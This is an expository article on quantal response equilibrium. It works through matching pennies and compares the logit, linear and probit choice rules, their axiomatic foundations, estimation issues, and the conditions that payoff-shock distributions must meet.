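# Quantal response equilibrium beyond the logit rule: which choice rules and shock distributions are admissible

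## Games, noisy choices and the equilibrium condition

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a model of games in which players choose better actions more often than worse ones, but don't always choose the best, and each player's expectations match how the others actually choose. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, introduced the model as a generalisation of Nash equilibrium, the standard solution concept of game theory, and fitted it to data from several experiments. Economists have since used it to analyse laboratory experiments on auctions, bargaining, voting and many other topics. Most of that work assumes that the noise in players' choices follows the logit rule, under which choice probabilities are proportional to an exponential of expected payoff. The model does not require this rule, and researchers disagree about which others could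 replace it.

### Matching pennies and its Nash equilibrium

A finite game has a finite set of players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. The running example is an asymmetric version of matching pennies from *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005). Row chooses Up or Down, and Column simultaneously chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's payoff first.

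| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Being predictable is a disadvantage in this game. If Column knows that Row will play Up, Column plays Right and wins. The players may therefore want to use mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a list of probabilities, one for each of a player's actions. If Column plays Left with probability p and Row plays Up with probability q, Row's expected payoff is 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1 from Up and −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p from Down. These two payoffs form Row's expected payoff vector. Row's gain from choosing Up instead of Down is their difference, 12p − 2. Column's gain from choosing Left instead of Right is likewise 2 − 4q.

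A Nash equilibrium is a profile of mixed strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by deviating alone. Players therefore put positive probability only on actions that are best given what the others do. In matching pennies, no pair of single actions meets this condition, because the loser would always switch. Both players must mix, which requires each to be indifferent between the two actions. Row is indifferent when 12p − 2 = 0, so p = 1/6. Column is indifferent when 2 − 4q = 0, so q = 1/2.

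Each player's equilibrium probability is thus determined by the *other* player's payoffs. If the 9 is replaced by any prize X larger than −1, Row's gain from Up becomes (X + 3)p − 2, and Column's equilibrium probability of Left becomes 2/(X + 3). Row's probability of Up stays at 1/2 whatever X is. If the prize rises from 1 to 9, Column's probability of Left should therefore fall from 1/2 to 1/6, while Row should play as before, even though only Row's payoffs have changed.

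Laboratory subjects do respond to changes in their own payoffs. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, report from earlier experiments that in a close relative of this game with a top prize of 10, people in Row's position tend to choose the action with the large prize more than half the time. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) discusses three versions that Goeree and Holt ran in 2001. Play was very close to Nash equilibrium in the symmetric game and far from it in the two where only one of Row's payoffs had changed.

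One problem is that an exact best response does not depend on the size of the payoff difference. Row's best response is to play Up with certainty both at p = 0.17, where Up is worth 0.04 more than Down, and at p = 1, where it is worth 10 more.

### From best response to quantal response

Psychologists had observed gradual choice long before McKelvey and Palfrey applied it to games. When experimenters ask which of two lights is brighter, subjects rarely err if the difference is large, but their answers approach 50-50 as the difference shrinks. McKelvey and Palfrey replaced the best response with a quantal response function, or choice rule, which maps a player's expected payoff vector to the probabilities with which the player takes each action.

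Games add a complication that lamps do not. The brightness of a lamp is a fact about the lamp, but the expected payoff of an action depends on what the other players do, and they are noisy too. The model deals with this by a consistency requirement. Let σ be a profile of choice probabilities for all players, u(σ) the expected payoff vectors that result when everybody plays according to σ, and Q the players' quantal response functions taken together. Then σ is a quantal response equilibrium if

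σ = Q(u(σ)).

Choice probabilities form a quantal response equilibrium if applying the choice rules to the expected payoffs they imply gives the same probabilities. Players in this equilibrium make mistakes, or appear to an outside observer to make them, but they hold correct beliefs about how often everyone else chooses each action.

A simple rule makes this concrete. Robert Rosenthal proposed a model in 1989 in which choice probabilities rise linearly with expected payoffs. For two actions, let each player take an action with probability 1/2 plus s times the gain from it, cut off at 0 and 1, where the slope s measures how sharply the player reacts. In matching pennies the equilibrium condition is then a pair of linear equations:

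q = 1/2 + s(12p − 2)

p = 1/2 + s(2 − 4q)

Their solution is p = (1/2 + 8s²)/(1 + 48s²) and q = 1/2 + 4s/(1 + 48s²).

| Slope s | Probability of Left (p) | Probability of Up (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| no limit | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Row plays Up more than half the time at every positive finite slope. If the prize is 1 instead of 9, both players choose each action with probability 1/2 at every slope. Under this rule, then, raising Row's own payoff makes Row play Up more often, as laboratory subjects do.

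The equilibrium condition also makes each player respond to the other's noise, which simply adding noise to a Nash equilibrium would not do. Take s = 0.05 and suppose Row expects Column to play Left with probability 0.5. Up is then worth 4 more than Down, and Row plays it with probability 0.70. In response, Column reduces the probability of Left to 0.46, which lowers the value of Up, and Row's probability of Up settles at about 0.68. The feedback is mild here, but it can be very large. In the 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues describe a pricing experiment in which two sellers chose prices between 60 and 160 and each had a reason to undercut the other, so the only Nash equilibrium was 60. In the treatment where the higher-priced seller lost few sales, the average price was 121. The logit version of QRE, with a noise level estimated from a different experiment, predicted 128, because a seller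 who expects some high prices from the other has less to lose by pricing high.

### Earlier uses of noise in game theory

Game theorists added randomness to games before 1995, but mostly as a temporary device. In 1973, John Harsanyi explained mixed strategies by adding small random disturbances to payoffs. Each player sees only their own disturbance and does what is strictly best given it, so nobody deliberately randomises, but their behaviour looks random to opponents. Harsanyi then let the disturbances shrink to zero, which left a Nash equilibrium of the original game. QRE keeps the noise at a fixed size. In the table, Harsanyi's limit corresponds to the bottom row, where Row is back at 1/2 and Row's own prize no longer has an effect. Harsanyi attached a disturbance to each combination of actions, whereas McKelvey and Palfrey attached one to each of a player's own actions.

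The other precedent is trembles, in which players occasionally choose an action by accident. Reinhard Selten, and later Roger Myerson, asked which Nash equilibria would survive them. Their trembles also become negligible in the limit, although Myerson made trembles rarer when they reduced a player's payoff more. In the early 1990s, some experimental economists kept the probability of a tremble fixed, but their trembles did not depend on payoffs.

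Such payoff-independent trembles cannot explain the own-payoff effect in matching pennies, at least when they are moderately rare. Suppose a coin flip replaces each player's intended choice with probability ε, and both players know this. As long as ε is below 1/3, the players can adjust their intended choices to offset the accidents, and the only equilibrium still has overall frequencies of p = 1/6 and q = 1/2. To produce the effect at these error rates, the chance of a mistake has to depend on how much the mistake lowers the player's payoff.

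### What the noise stands for

The noise in players' choices can be interpreted as error. Players misjudge what an action is worth, as subjects misjudge the brightness of a light, perhaps because working out expected payoffs takes effort. The noise can also be interpreted as tastes that the modeller does not observe, such as envy, altruism or an attitude to risk, in which case players make no mistakes. A payoff shock, a random term added to an action's expected payoff and seen only by the player choosing, can represent either.

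The taste reading has the firmer link to standard theory. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, explain that a QRE is an ordinary equilibrium of a game with private information if the shocks are independent across players, each player privately knows their own, and everyone knows the payoffs and the shock distributions. They also point out that the gap between a player's true and modelled payoffs will in general depend on what the opponents do, whereas QRE treats it as a random variable that does not. For example, if Row gets an unmodelled thrill v from winning, this adds v(2p − 1) to the gain from Up, an amount that changes with Column's behaviour. Ignoring this dependence may be harmless within one game but a poor approximation across several.

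Randomness in choices may also come from differences between people. Liu and Maccheroni (2021), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, treat each player as a population, for example health-care workers deciding whether to take a vaccine, whose members differ in underlying health. Each member optimises without randomising, and a choice probability is the share of the population that takes an action. People may also differ in how noisy their choices are. Golman, in *Quantal Response*, shows that a population of such people, each of whom fits a standard model, behaves on average like a single representative player, but that in large enough games no independent and identically distributed shocks would generate that player's choice rule.

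One can also leave the noise uninterpreted and treat Q as a device for smoothing out best responses, and experimenters are mostly agnostic in practice. But the interpretation affects which rules make sense. If the noise consists of tastes, payoff-maximising people with varying tastes must be able to generate Q, a requirement that does not apply if the noise consists of mistakes. Liu and Maccheroni give the example of noisy introspection, a model in which choices become more random at each further step of reasoning about what others think. This increase is natural for mistakes, which accumulate as the reasoning gets longer, but hard to reconcile with a fixed, commonly known distribution of tastes.

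None of these readings explains why players' beliefs should be correct. Liu and Maccheroni ask what follows if it is common knowledge that everyone maximises and how the shocks are distributed. In symmetric matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0 and shocks spread evenly between −2 and 2, these assumptions are enough to make beliefs correct. A share of 9/32 of each population will choose Heads whatever they believe, and another 9/32 will choose Tails. Players who know this can rule out some beliefs about their opponents, which raises both minimum shares, and repeating the argument raises each to 1/2, the QRE. In an asymmetric version with a prize of 9 and a less spread-out shock distribution, the minimum shares stay close to zero and reasoning alone excludes almost nothing. Correct beliefs are therefore a separate assumption, and probably a safer one for subjects who have played many rounds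 than for newcomers.

### Existence and how little it requires

Continuity of Q is enough to guarantee that a finite game has a QRE. Let Σ be the set of all profiles of choice probabilities. In matching pennies, Σ is the square of pairs (p, q) with both numbers between 0 and 1. In any finite game, Σ is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. Expected payoffs are sums of products of payoffs and probabilities, so u(σ) is continuous in σ. If Q is also continuous, the function that takes σ to Q(u(σ)) maps Σ continuously into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at least one σ in Σ then satisfies the equilibrium condition σ = Q(u(σ)).

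*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) goes through these steps for the logit rule, but they use only the continuity of the exponential. The argument requires neither payoff shocks nor that players favour better actions. For example, if the sign of the linear rule is reversed, so that each player takes an action with probability 1/2 *minus* 0.05 times the gain from it, matching pennies still has an equilibrium, at p = 13/28 and q = 9/28. In that equilibrium, Row plays Up about a third of the time although Up is worth about 3.6 more than Down. McKelvey and Palfrey (1996), in *A Statistical Theory of Equilibrium in Games*, call it the key feature of QRE that players choose better strategies more often than worse ones, but the fixed-point condition does not guarantee this, so it has to come from Q.

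If Q may ignore payoffs, QRE can fit any observed choice frequencies. For any profile of choice probabilities, a rule that returns that profile whatever the payoffs are is continuous and has the profile as its QRE. Such a rule is artificial, but Haile and colleagues prove that rules derived from mean-zero payoff shocks can also fit any behaviour in which every action has positive probability, unless the modeller restricts the shocks further.

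Authors who define the equilibrium generally therefore add conditions to the definition. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), for instance, requires Q to be continuous, give every action positive probability and favour actions with higher expected payoffs. Others impose more conditions or different ones, and each choice changes what the model can predict.

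## The case for the logit rule

The logit rule is the tightest restriction on Q in common use, because it fixes the whole function up to one number. A player takes action j with probability

P_j = exp(λu_j) / Σ_k exp(λu_k),

where u_j is the expected payoff of action j, the sum runs over all of the player's actions, and λ ≥ 0 is the precision. Dividing one probability by another removes the sum and leaves P_j/P_k = exp(λ(u_j − u_k)). Each extra unit of expected payoff therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^λ.

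When λ is ln 3, or about 1.1, this factor is 3 and matching pennies has an exact solution. Suppose Column plays Left with probability p = 1/4. Row's gain from Up is 12 × 1/4 − 2 = 1, so Row's odds of Up are 3 to 1 and q = 3/4. Column's gain from Left is then 2 − 4 × 3/4 = −1, so the odds of Left are 1 to 3, which gives p = 1/4 again. No other pair of probabilities is a solution at this λ, because a higher p raises q and a higher q lowers p.

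| Precision λ | Probability of Left (p) | Probability of Up (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| ln 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| no limit | 1/6 | 1/2 |

Exact solutions like this one are rare, but Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, found that some can be located by solving linear equations. In matching pennies, one looks for a point where Row's gain from Up equals Column's loss from Left, so 12p − 2 = 4q − 2. Players with the same precision are then equally likely to choose their better actions, so q = 1 − p. The two equations give p = 1/4 and q = 3/4, and the odds determine λ.

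### Independent Gumbel shocks

The logit rule can be derived by adding a random shock to each action's expected payoff and having the player take the action with the highest sum. Haile and colleagues note that in most applications of QRE the shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value (Gumbel) distribution. Such a shock falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−λx)) and has a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ.

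To find the probability of action j, hold its shock fixed at x and write t for e^(−λx). Action k loses to j if its own shock is below x + u_j − u_k, which happens with probability exp(−t·e^(λ(u_k − u_j))). The shocks are independent, so the probabilities for all the rival actions multiply and their exponents add up. It remains to average over the shock of j itself. When that shock is Gumbel, t has the density e^(−t), which contributes one more term to the exponent. With S for the sum of e^(λ(u_k − u_j)) over all actions, including j,

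P_j = ∫ e^(−tS) dt = 1/S,

where t runs from zero to infinity. Multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by e^(λu_j) gives the logit formula.

The Gumbel distribution approximates the largest of many independent draws from a normal or exponential distribution, after suitable recentring and rescaling. If "charge 100" covers many slightly different ways of charging 100, and the seller picks whichever seems best, we would expect shocks of roughly this shape. Normally distributed shocks give a different rule, known as probit. With two actions, the two rules can be scaled so that their choice probabilities always stay within one percentage point of each other. The relative difference is larger when mistakes are rare, which matters below.

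### Luce's axiom and added constants

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from choice probabilities instead of shocks. His axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), requires that the ratio of two actions' probabilities not depend on the other actions. If only payoffs matter, the ratio P_a/P_b is then a function h(u_a, u_b) of the two actions' expected payoffs. With a third action c, the ratio of a to b times the ratio of b to c must equal the ratio of a to c. This is possible only if h(x, y) has the form g(x)/g(y), so each action's probability is proportional to g of its expected payoff.

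IIA does not determine g. The simplest choice is g(u) = u, the Luce ratio rule, under which actions worth 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Goeree and colleagues point out two problems with using it in games. It is undefined when payoffs can be negative, as in matching pennies, and its probabilities change when one adds a constant to every payoff. If an experimenter pays each participant a show-up fee of 10, the probabilities in the example become 11/23 and 12/23. The fee makes the two actions almost equally likely, although it changes no best response or Nash equilibrium.

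Translation invariance excludes this effect. It requires g(x + c)/g(y + c) = g(x)/g(y) for every constant c. Setting y = 0 and scaling g so that g(0) = 1 gives

g(x + c) = g(x)g(c),

which is known as Cauchy's functional equation. It implies that g(2) = g(1)², that g(1/2) is the square root of g(1), and so on for every fraction. If g is continuous, the fractions determine it everywhere, so g(x) = e^(λx), with λ ≥ 0 if players favour higher payoffs. The logit rule is thus the only continuous one that satisfies both IIA and translation invariance, gives every action positive probability and never favours worse actions.

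A two-action game has no other actions for the ratio of choice probabilities to depend on, so IIA alone does not restrict behaviour there. The IIA argument supports logit in matching pennies only if the same rule also covers choices among three or more actions.

### Expected payoff plus entropy

One can also obtain the logit rule without any random shocks, by letting the player choose probabilities directly. The entropy of a list of probabilities is −Σ P_j ln P_j. It is zero when one action is certain and largest when all actions are equally likely. Let the player maximise

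Σ P_j u_j − µ Σ P_j ln P_j,

that is, expected payoff plus µ times entropy, where µ = 1/λ is the noise scale. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one action to another must bring no benefit, so u_j − µ ln P_j is the same for every action. Hence ln P_j − ln P_k = λ(u_j − u_k), which is the logit rule. The objective is strictly concave, so there is only one optimum.

In the solution at λ = ln 3, for example, Up is worth 1.5 to Row and Down is worth 0.5. Always playing Up yields a total of 1.50, a coin flip yields 1.63, and the logit probabilities yield 1.76. The penalty on precision is large enough that Row does better by sometimes playing Down.

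Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2023), in *Smooth Nash Equilibria*, describe QRE as Nash equilibria of a modified game in which each player's payoff includes an entropy term. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, explain a statistical reading. With expected payoffs held fixed, logit probabilities have the highest entropy of any that achieve a given total payoff. An observer who knew only how well the players did on average, and wanted to assume as little else as possible, would therefore choose logit probabilities. On this reading, λ is the rate at which randomness trades off against payoff.

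### Unrelated decisions

A more recent argument considers a player who faces two unrelated choices at once, with payoffs that add up. A modeller can describe this as two decisions with two actions each, or as one decision with four actions, one for each pair. Suppose the player chooses each action with probability proportional to g of its payoff. Applying this rule to each choice separately gives a pair with payoffs u and v a probability proportional to g(u)g(v). Applying it to the four pairs gives a probability proportional to g(u + v). With g(0) set to 1, the two descriptions agree for all payoffs only if g(u + v) = g(u)g(v), which is Cauchy's equation again.

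The Luce ratio rule fails this test. Suppose a player makes two choices, each between a good action worth 3 and a bad one worth 1. If the choices are modelled separately, the rule gives the good action probability 3/4 in each, so the player takes both good actions with probability 9/16. If they are modelled as a single choice among pairs of actions, the pairs are worth 6, 4, 4 and 2, and the rule gives the best pair a probability of only 6/16. Its prediction therefore depends on whether the modeller treats the choices as one decision or two. A logit player with the same odds of 3 to 1 in each choice takes the best pair with probability 9/16 in both cases.

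Sandomirskiy, Sung, Tamuz and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games*, extend the idea to games, without assuming a function g or any choice rule at all. Their starting point is a solution concept, which assigns to each finite game a set of mixed-strategy profiles, its solutions. They impose three conditions:

1. Expectation-monotonicity: in every solution, if one of a player's actions has a strictly higher expected payoff than another, the player takes it with at least as high a probability.
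2. Bracketing: if σ is a solution of one game and τ a solution of another with the same players, then playing σ and τ independently is a solution of the combined game, in which the players act in both games at once and add up their payoffs.
3. Anonymity: solutions do not depend on the names of the players.

Any solution concept that meets these conditions is a refinement of either Nash equilibrium or logit QRE. Either all its solutions in all games are Nash equilibria, or they are all logit QRE with the same λ, though the concept may leave out some of these equilibria.

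The main step of the proof compares odds across games. Suppose Row gains Δ by choosing a instead of b in one game, and the odds of a over b are r. In another game, Row gains Δ′ by choosing c instead of d, and the odds of c over d are r′. In the combined game, the pair (a, d) is worth more than (b, c) exactly when Δ exceeds Δ′. Monotonicity then requires P(a)P(d) ≥ P(b)P(c), which means r ≥ r′. So a larger gain never has lower odds than a smaller gain, even when the two gains are in different games.

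Equal gains must also come with equal odds. Suppose two equal positive gains had odds r and r′, with r larger. Combine n copies of the first game with n + 1 copies of the second. The n + 1 gains have a larger total than the n gains, but for large n their combined odds are lower, because (r′)^(n+1) < r^n. This violates monotonicity, so the odds depend only on the gain Δ. Combining games adds gains and multiplies odds, so the odds satisfy Cauchy's equation and must equal e^(λΔ). The exception is a player who never takes some worse action. The same comparisons then show that the player avoids worse actions in every game, which leads to Nash equilibrium. Anonymity gives all players the same λ.

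Under its conditions, the theorem excludes every regular QRE other than logit. Whether to accept those conditions depends largely on how monotonicity applies to bundles of unrelated choices. Suppose a player makes three separate choices by the probit rule, with gains of 3, 1.6 and 1.6 from choosing well, measured in standard deviations of the difference between two shocks. Getting only the first choice wrong loses 3, and getting only the other two wrong loses 3.2. But the player gets only the first wrong 0.12% of the time and only the other two wrong 0.30% of the time, because probit makes a single large mistake extremely rare. The bundle therefore violates monotonicity even though each choice satisfies it. A defender of probit can reply that nobody evaluates such bundles, so nothing is wrong with choosing a worse one more often. This reply seems reasonable to methodological purists, but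 it means giving up the principle that worse mistakes are rarer when decisions are considered together.

The theorem also implies that λ is the same in all games, because any two games can be combined. Users of logit who rely on the theorem therefore can't estimate a new λ for each experiment. Whether λ is in fact stable across games is an empirical question.

Both bracketing and monotonicity have weaker versions. For monotonicity, Sandomirskiy and colleagues also obtain generalisations of Nash equilibrium and logit QRE for players with other attitudes to risk, who don't rank actions by expected payoff. Bracketing can fail for a population even if each person treats decisions separately. If half the people choose at random and the other half follow the logit rule with odds of 9 to 1 for a gain of 1, the average probability of choosing the better action is 0.7 in a decision with that gain.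 In two such decisions, the share who choose the better action both times is 0.53, instead of the 0.7² = 0.49 that independence would imply, because people who are precise in one decision are precise in the other. *A Separability Foundation for Random Coefficients Logit* (2023), which deals with individual decisions instead of games, allows for this with a condition called independence of irrelevant decisions. Together with monotonicity and continuity, this condition characterises mixtures of logit rules whose coefficients can differ from person to person. The argument from separate decisions therefore supports the logit rule more strongly for individuals than for a population's average choices.

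### Estimation and the principal branch

Many researchers use the logit rule for practical reasons. Its probabilities have a closed form, whereas probit with three or more actions requires numerical integration. The logarithm of a choice probability is λu_j − ln Σ_k exp(λu_k), which makes likelihoods easy to write down. Every action has positive probability at any finite λ, so a single unexpected choice never gives the data a likelihood of zero, whereas it would under a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Bland and Turocy show that if expected payoffs are calculated from the observed frequencies of play, the best-fitting λ equates predicted and observed total payoffs, unless observed play earns no more than uniform randomisation would.

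The logit model is easier to refute because it has only one parameter. Haile and colleagues, who proved that unrestricted shocks can fit anything, grant that logit QRE generally form a set of curves. If two players have three actions each, four probabilities describe their behaviour, and a common λ confines these to curves in a four-dimensional space. In matching pennies, Row's probability of Up never exceeds about 0.78 on the curve, so data in which Row played Up 90% of the time would contradict the model at every λ.

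The logit rule gives a closed form for the choice rule but not for the equilibrium. *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium*, an online guide, warns that repeatedly computing responses to responses will not in general find a solution. In matching pennies at λ = ln 3, for example, the solution is p = 0.25. Starting from p = 0.26 and letting Row and then Column respond in each round moves p further from the solution each time, to 0.23, 0.29 and 0.18.

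A better method follows the equilibrium as λ grows. At λ = 0, all players choose uniformly in every game. In almost every game, a single smooth curve of logit QRE, which McKelvey and Palfrey called the principal branch, leads from this point to a Nash equilibrium as λ grows without limit. The endpoint must be a Nash equilibrium because if an action remains worse than another by some amount d, the odds of choosing it over the better action are e^(−λd), which tend to zero. The table above shows the principal branch of matching pennies.

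The branch can also select among Nash equilibria. Suppose two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A hare is worth 3, and a stag is worth 4 but only if both hunt it. Both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. At λ = 0 each hunter expects the other to hunt stag half the time, so stag is worth 2 on average and hare is better. As λ rises, both shift towards hare, which makes stag even less attractive, and the branch ends with both hunting hare. This is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in symmetric games with two actions is the one whose action does better against an opponent who plays each action half the time. Other logit equilibria may exist off the principal branch at large λ. The branch can also turn back before continuing to higher λ, so one can't always follow it by raising λ in small steps.

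In *A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence*, Turocy (2005) showed how to trace such curves efficiently. Gambit, a software package for game theory, uses this approach. It predicts the next point on the curve with a differential equation, then corrects the prediction with Newton's method.

Other choice rules can also select an equilibrium in this way. For two-player games with two actions each, Friedman and Mauersberger give conditions on payoffs under which a family of symmetric choice rules all select the same Nash equilibrium. Their result makes the selection more credible when the conditions hold, but weakens it as a reason to prefer logit.

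### Is the functional form arbitrary?

Friedman and Mauersberger call the logit form "somewhat arbitrary", and say the same of the entropy cost from which others have derived it. Their criticism of that derivation is reasonable, and it also applies to deriving the rule from Gumbel shocks. Someone who doubts the exponential formula has no obvious reason to accept a particular cost or shock distribution that leads to it. A player with a different convex cost function would also choose smoothly, but not by the logit rule.

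The strongest reply is that entropy, unlike most other costs, is additive across independent choices and falls when the choices are correlated, so a player who faces two unrelated decisions does best by treating them separately. But this repeats the argument from unrelated decisions. That argument and the one from Luce's axiom provide most of the support for the logit rule, because they start from properties that one can assess without having the logit formula in mind.

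The choice of formula may also make little difference in small games. The linear rule with a slope of 1/4 gives odds of 3 to 1 for a gain of 1. Its equilibrium in matching pennies is p = 1/4 and q = 3/4, the same as logit's at λ = ln 3, so data from that point would fit both rules equally well. The highest probability of Up that the linear rule can produce is 0.79, and logit's is 0.78. Using logit as a default therefore does little harm here, but a good fit in such a game is hardly evidence for logit in particular.

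### Payoff units

Precision is measured in inverse units of payoff, so expressing payoffs in cents instead of dollars divides λ by 100 and changes nothing else. Doubling the actual stakes while holding λ fixed changes the predicted choices, and that prediction may or may not be true. For example, if λ stays at ln 3 and all payoffs in matching pennies double, Row's probability of Up falls from 0.75 to about 0.66, closer to Nash equilibrium.

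Any continuous, translation-invariant rule for two actions that responds to payoffs must depend on the units in which they are measured. If rescaling payoffs had no effect, a payoff difference of 1 would have the same effect as a difference of one thousandth or one millionth and, by continuity, the same effect as no difference. A power version of the Luce ratio rule is unaffected by rescaling, but its choice probabilities change when the same constant is added to every payoff.

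The more serious difficulty is that, if all players share one λ, the model's predictions depend on the size of one player's payoffs relative to another's, whereas Nash equilibrium predictions do not. Suppose Row and Column each choose A or B. If both choose A, Row gets 4 and Column gets 1. If both choose B, Row gets 1 and Column gets 5. Otherwise both get nothing. Against uniform play, Row prefers A and Column prefers B. On the principal branch, by λ = 0.69 Column chooses B often enough that Row no longer prefers A, and the branch ends with both choosing B.

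Tripling Row's payoffs, to 12 and 3, leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. But Row now reacts more sharply at each λ, Column chooses A more than half the time once λ passes 0.36, and the branch ends with both choosing A. The equilibrium that the principal branch selects can therefore depend on the units of one player's payoffs.

Modellers can give each player a separate λ. This avoids comparing payoffs across players, but it adds parameters and makes the selected equilibrium depend on the ratio of the λs. A common λ is easier to defend in experiments that pay everyone in the same currency, especially when the experimenter assigns roles at random. It is harder to defend for, say, a firm and a regulator.

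### The strength of IIA

Under IIA, when one action improves, the probabilities of all the others fall by the same proportion. Suppose a seller can charge 100, 101 or 160, and all three prices are equally profitable in expectation. At λ = ln 3, if charging 100 becomes more profitable by 1, its probability rises from 1/3 to 3/5, and the other two fall from 1/3 to 1/5 each. One would expect the probability of 101 to fall more than that of 160, because a seller who overestimates the profit from charging 101 has probably overestimated the profit from charging 100 as well, and so should be among the first to switch when 100 improves. Independent shocks rule out this correlation between errors. The best-known consequence is that splitting one action into two identical copies raises its total probability.

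Defenders can point out that the problem is mild or absent in the many laboratory games that have only two or three clearly distinct actions. They can also attribute some violations of IIA to differences between people, since a mixture of logit players with different precisions violates IIA even though each player satisfies it. But varying λ does not help with the three prices, because a logit player with any λ chooses 101 and 160 with equal probability when they are equally profitable. Correcting the pattern requires information about which actions are similar, which expected payoffs alone do not provide.

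## The case for additive payoff shocks, and the conditions they must meet

If payoff shocks need not be independent, they can reflect similarity between actions, such as setting a price of 100 or 101. This is one reason to keep the Gumbel derivation's assumption that players maximise expected payoff plus a shock, while dropping the Gumbel distribution. A QRE whose choice rules arise in this way is called a structural QRE, and McKelvey and Palfrey treated logit as one specification of it.

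The structural view has the advantage that players still optimise. Liu and Maccheroni link it to what psychologists call the random utility model, in which utility varies and players choose the best option given their utility at that moment. If we start from the choice rule instead, utility is fixed and players respond to it randomly, which implies bounded rationality.

### From shocks to choice probabilities

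Suppose a player has J actions with expected payoffs u_1, …, u_J and shocks ε_1, …, ε_J with joint density f. The player takes action j if u_j + ε_j is at least as large as u_k + ε_k for every other action k. Let R_j(u) be the set of shock vectors for which this holds. The probability of action j is then

P_j(u) = ∫ f(ε) dε, taken over R_j(u).

With two actions, only the difference between the shocks matters, and the integral reduces to P_1 = F(u_1 − u_2), where F is the distribution function of ε_2 − ε_1. A structural QRE of matching pennies therefore solves q = F(12p − 2) and p = G(2 − 4q), with F for Row and G for Column. Rosenthal's linear rule follows when the difference between the shocks is uniformly distributed.

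### Conditions on the shocks

If the shocks have a density, two actions tie for best with probability zero, so each vector of expected payoffs leads to unique choice probabilities, as *The paradox of monotone structural QRE* (2019) notes. These probabilities change only slightly when payoffs change slightly, so the choice rule is continuous and Brouwer's theorem guarantees an equilibrium. Without a density, ties can occur with positive probability. With no shocks, for example, a player with two actions tied for best may mix them in any proportion, and the choice rule becomes the set-valued best response of Nash equilibrium. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (Gui and Taşkesen, 2025) covers arbitrary shock distributions by allowing every possible way of breaking ties.

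Full support means the density is positive at every shock vector. Every action then has positive probability, and its probability strictly rises with its payoff. Independent shocks drawn uniformly between −2 and 2 don't have full support. Two such shocks never differ by more than 4, so the player never takes an action worth over 4 less than another. In matching pennies, Row would play Up with certainty whenever Column chose Left more than half the time, and one observation of Down would then refute the model.

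Independence across players means that Row can learn nothing about Column's play from Row's own shocks. If the two players' shocks were correlated, a Row player with a high shock for Up would have reason to expect different behaviour from Column, and u(σ) would no longer describe the payoffs that Row compares. Independence is one of the conditions, set out earlier, for a QRE to be a Bayesian equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium of a game with private information. Researchers can test independence by checking whether the two players' actions are correlated across matches. Haile and colleagues point out that this requires looking at the players separately, whereas experimenters usually pool them in symmetric games.

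The usual requirement that shocks have mean zero is partly a normalisation. Adding the same constant to all of a player's shocks changes no choice, so their common mean is irrelevant. For example, the Gumbel shocks behind the logit rule have a mean of about 0.58/λ, and subtracting it leaves the rule unchanged. But it does matter that the means are equal, because a higher mean for one action amounts to a bonus for choosing it, and a modeller who could set these bonuses freely could fit any behaviour. Golman (2011) points out in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents* that the existence of an equilibrium does not depend on the means being equal or zero.

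Exchangeability guarantees that players favour better actions, which none of the conditions above does. Shocks are exchangeable if permuting them among a player's actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Suppose action a has a higher expected payoff than action b, and take any shock vector at which the player chooses b. If we swap the shocks of a and b, the shock that made b the best choice is now added to a's higher payoff, so a beats every other action, including b, whose total has fallen. Every draw that leads to b therefore becomes one that leads to a when the shocks are swapped. Exchangeability makes the two draws equally likely, so a is at least as probable as b. With full support a is strictly more probable, because some draws, such as those with equal shocks for a and b, can lead to a both before and after the swap.

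Goeree and colleagues prove the same result using label independence, which means that permuting the payoffs permutes the choice probabilities in the same way. For example, if payoffs of 1, 2 and 3 give choice probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, then payoffs of 2, 3 and 1 must give 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

Exchangeability is a weaker condition than requiring shocks to be independent and identically distributed. Rosenthal's linear rule, for example, needs the difference between two shocks to be uniformly distributed. Two independent draws from the same distribution cannot have a uniform difference, because the characteristic function of their difference is never negative, while that of a uniform variable sometimes is. Exchangeable shocks can. Let D be uniform on an interval centred on zero, and let the shocks to the two actions be D/2 and −D/2, each plus the same random term, which gives the shocks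 a density without affecting any choice.

The last condition, invariance, requires the shock distribution to stay the same when the game's payoffs change. It allows predictions from one game to another but does not restrict behaviour within a single game.

| Shocks to a player's actions | Density | Full support | Exchangeable | Resulting choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gumbel, same scale | yes | yes | yes | logit; monotone |
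| Independent normal, same variance | yes | yes | yes | probit; monotone |
| Independent uniform, same range | yes | no | yes | weakly monotone; can exclude bad actions |
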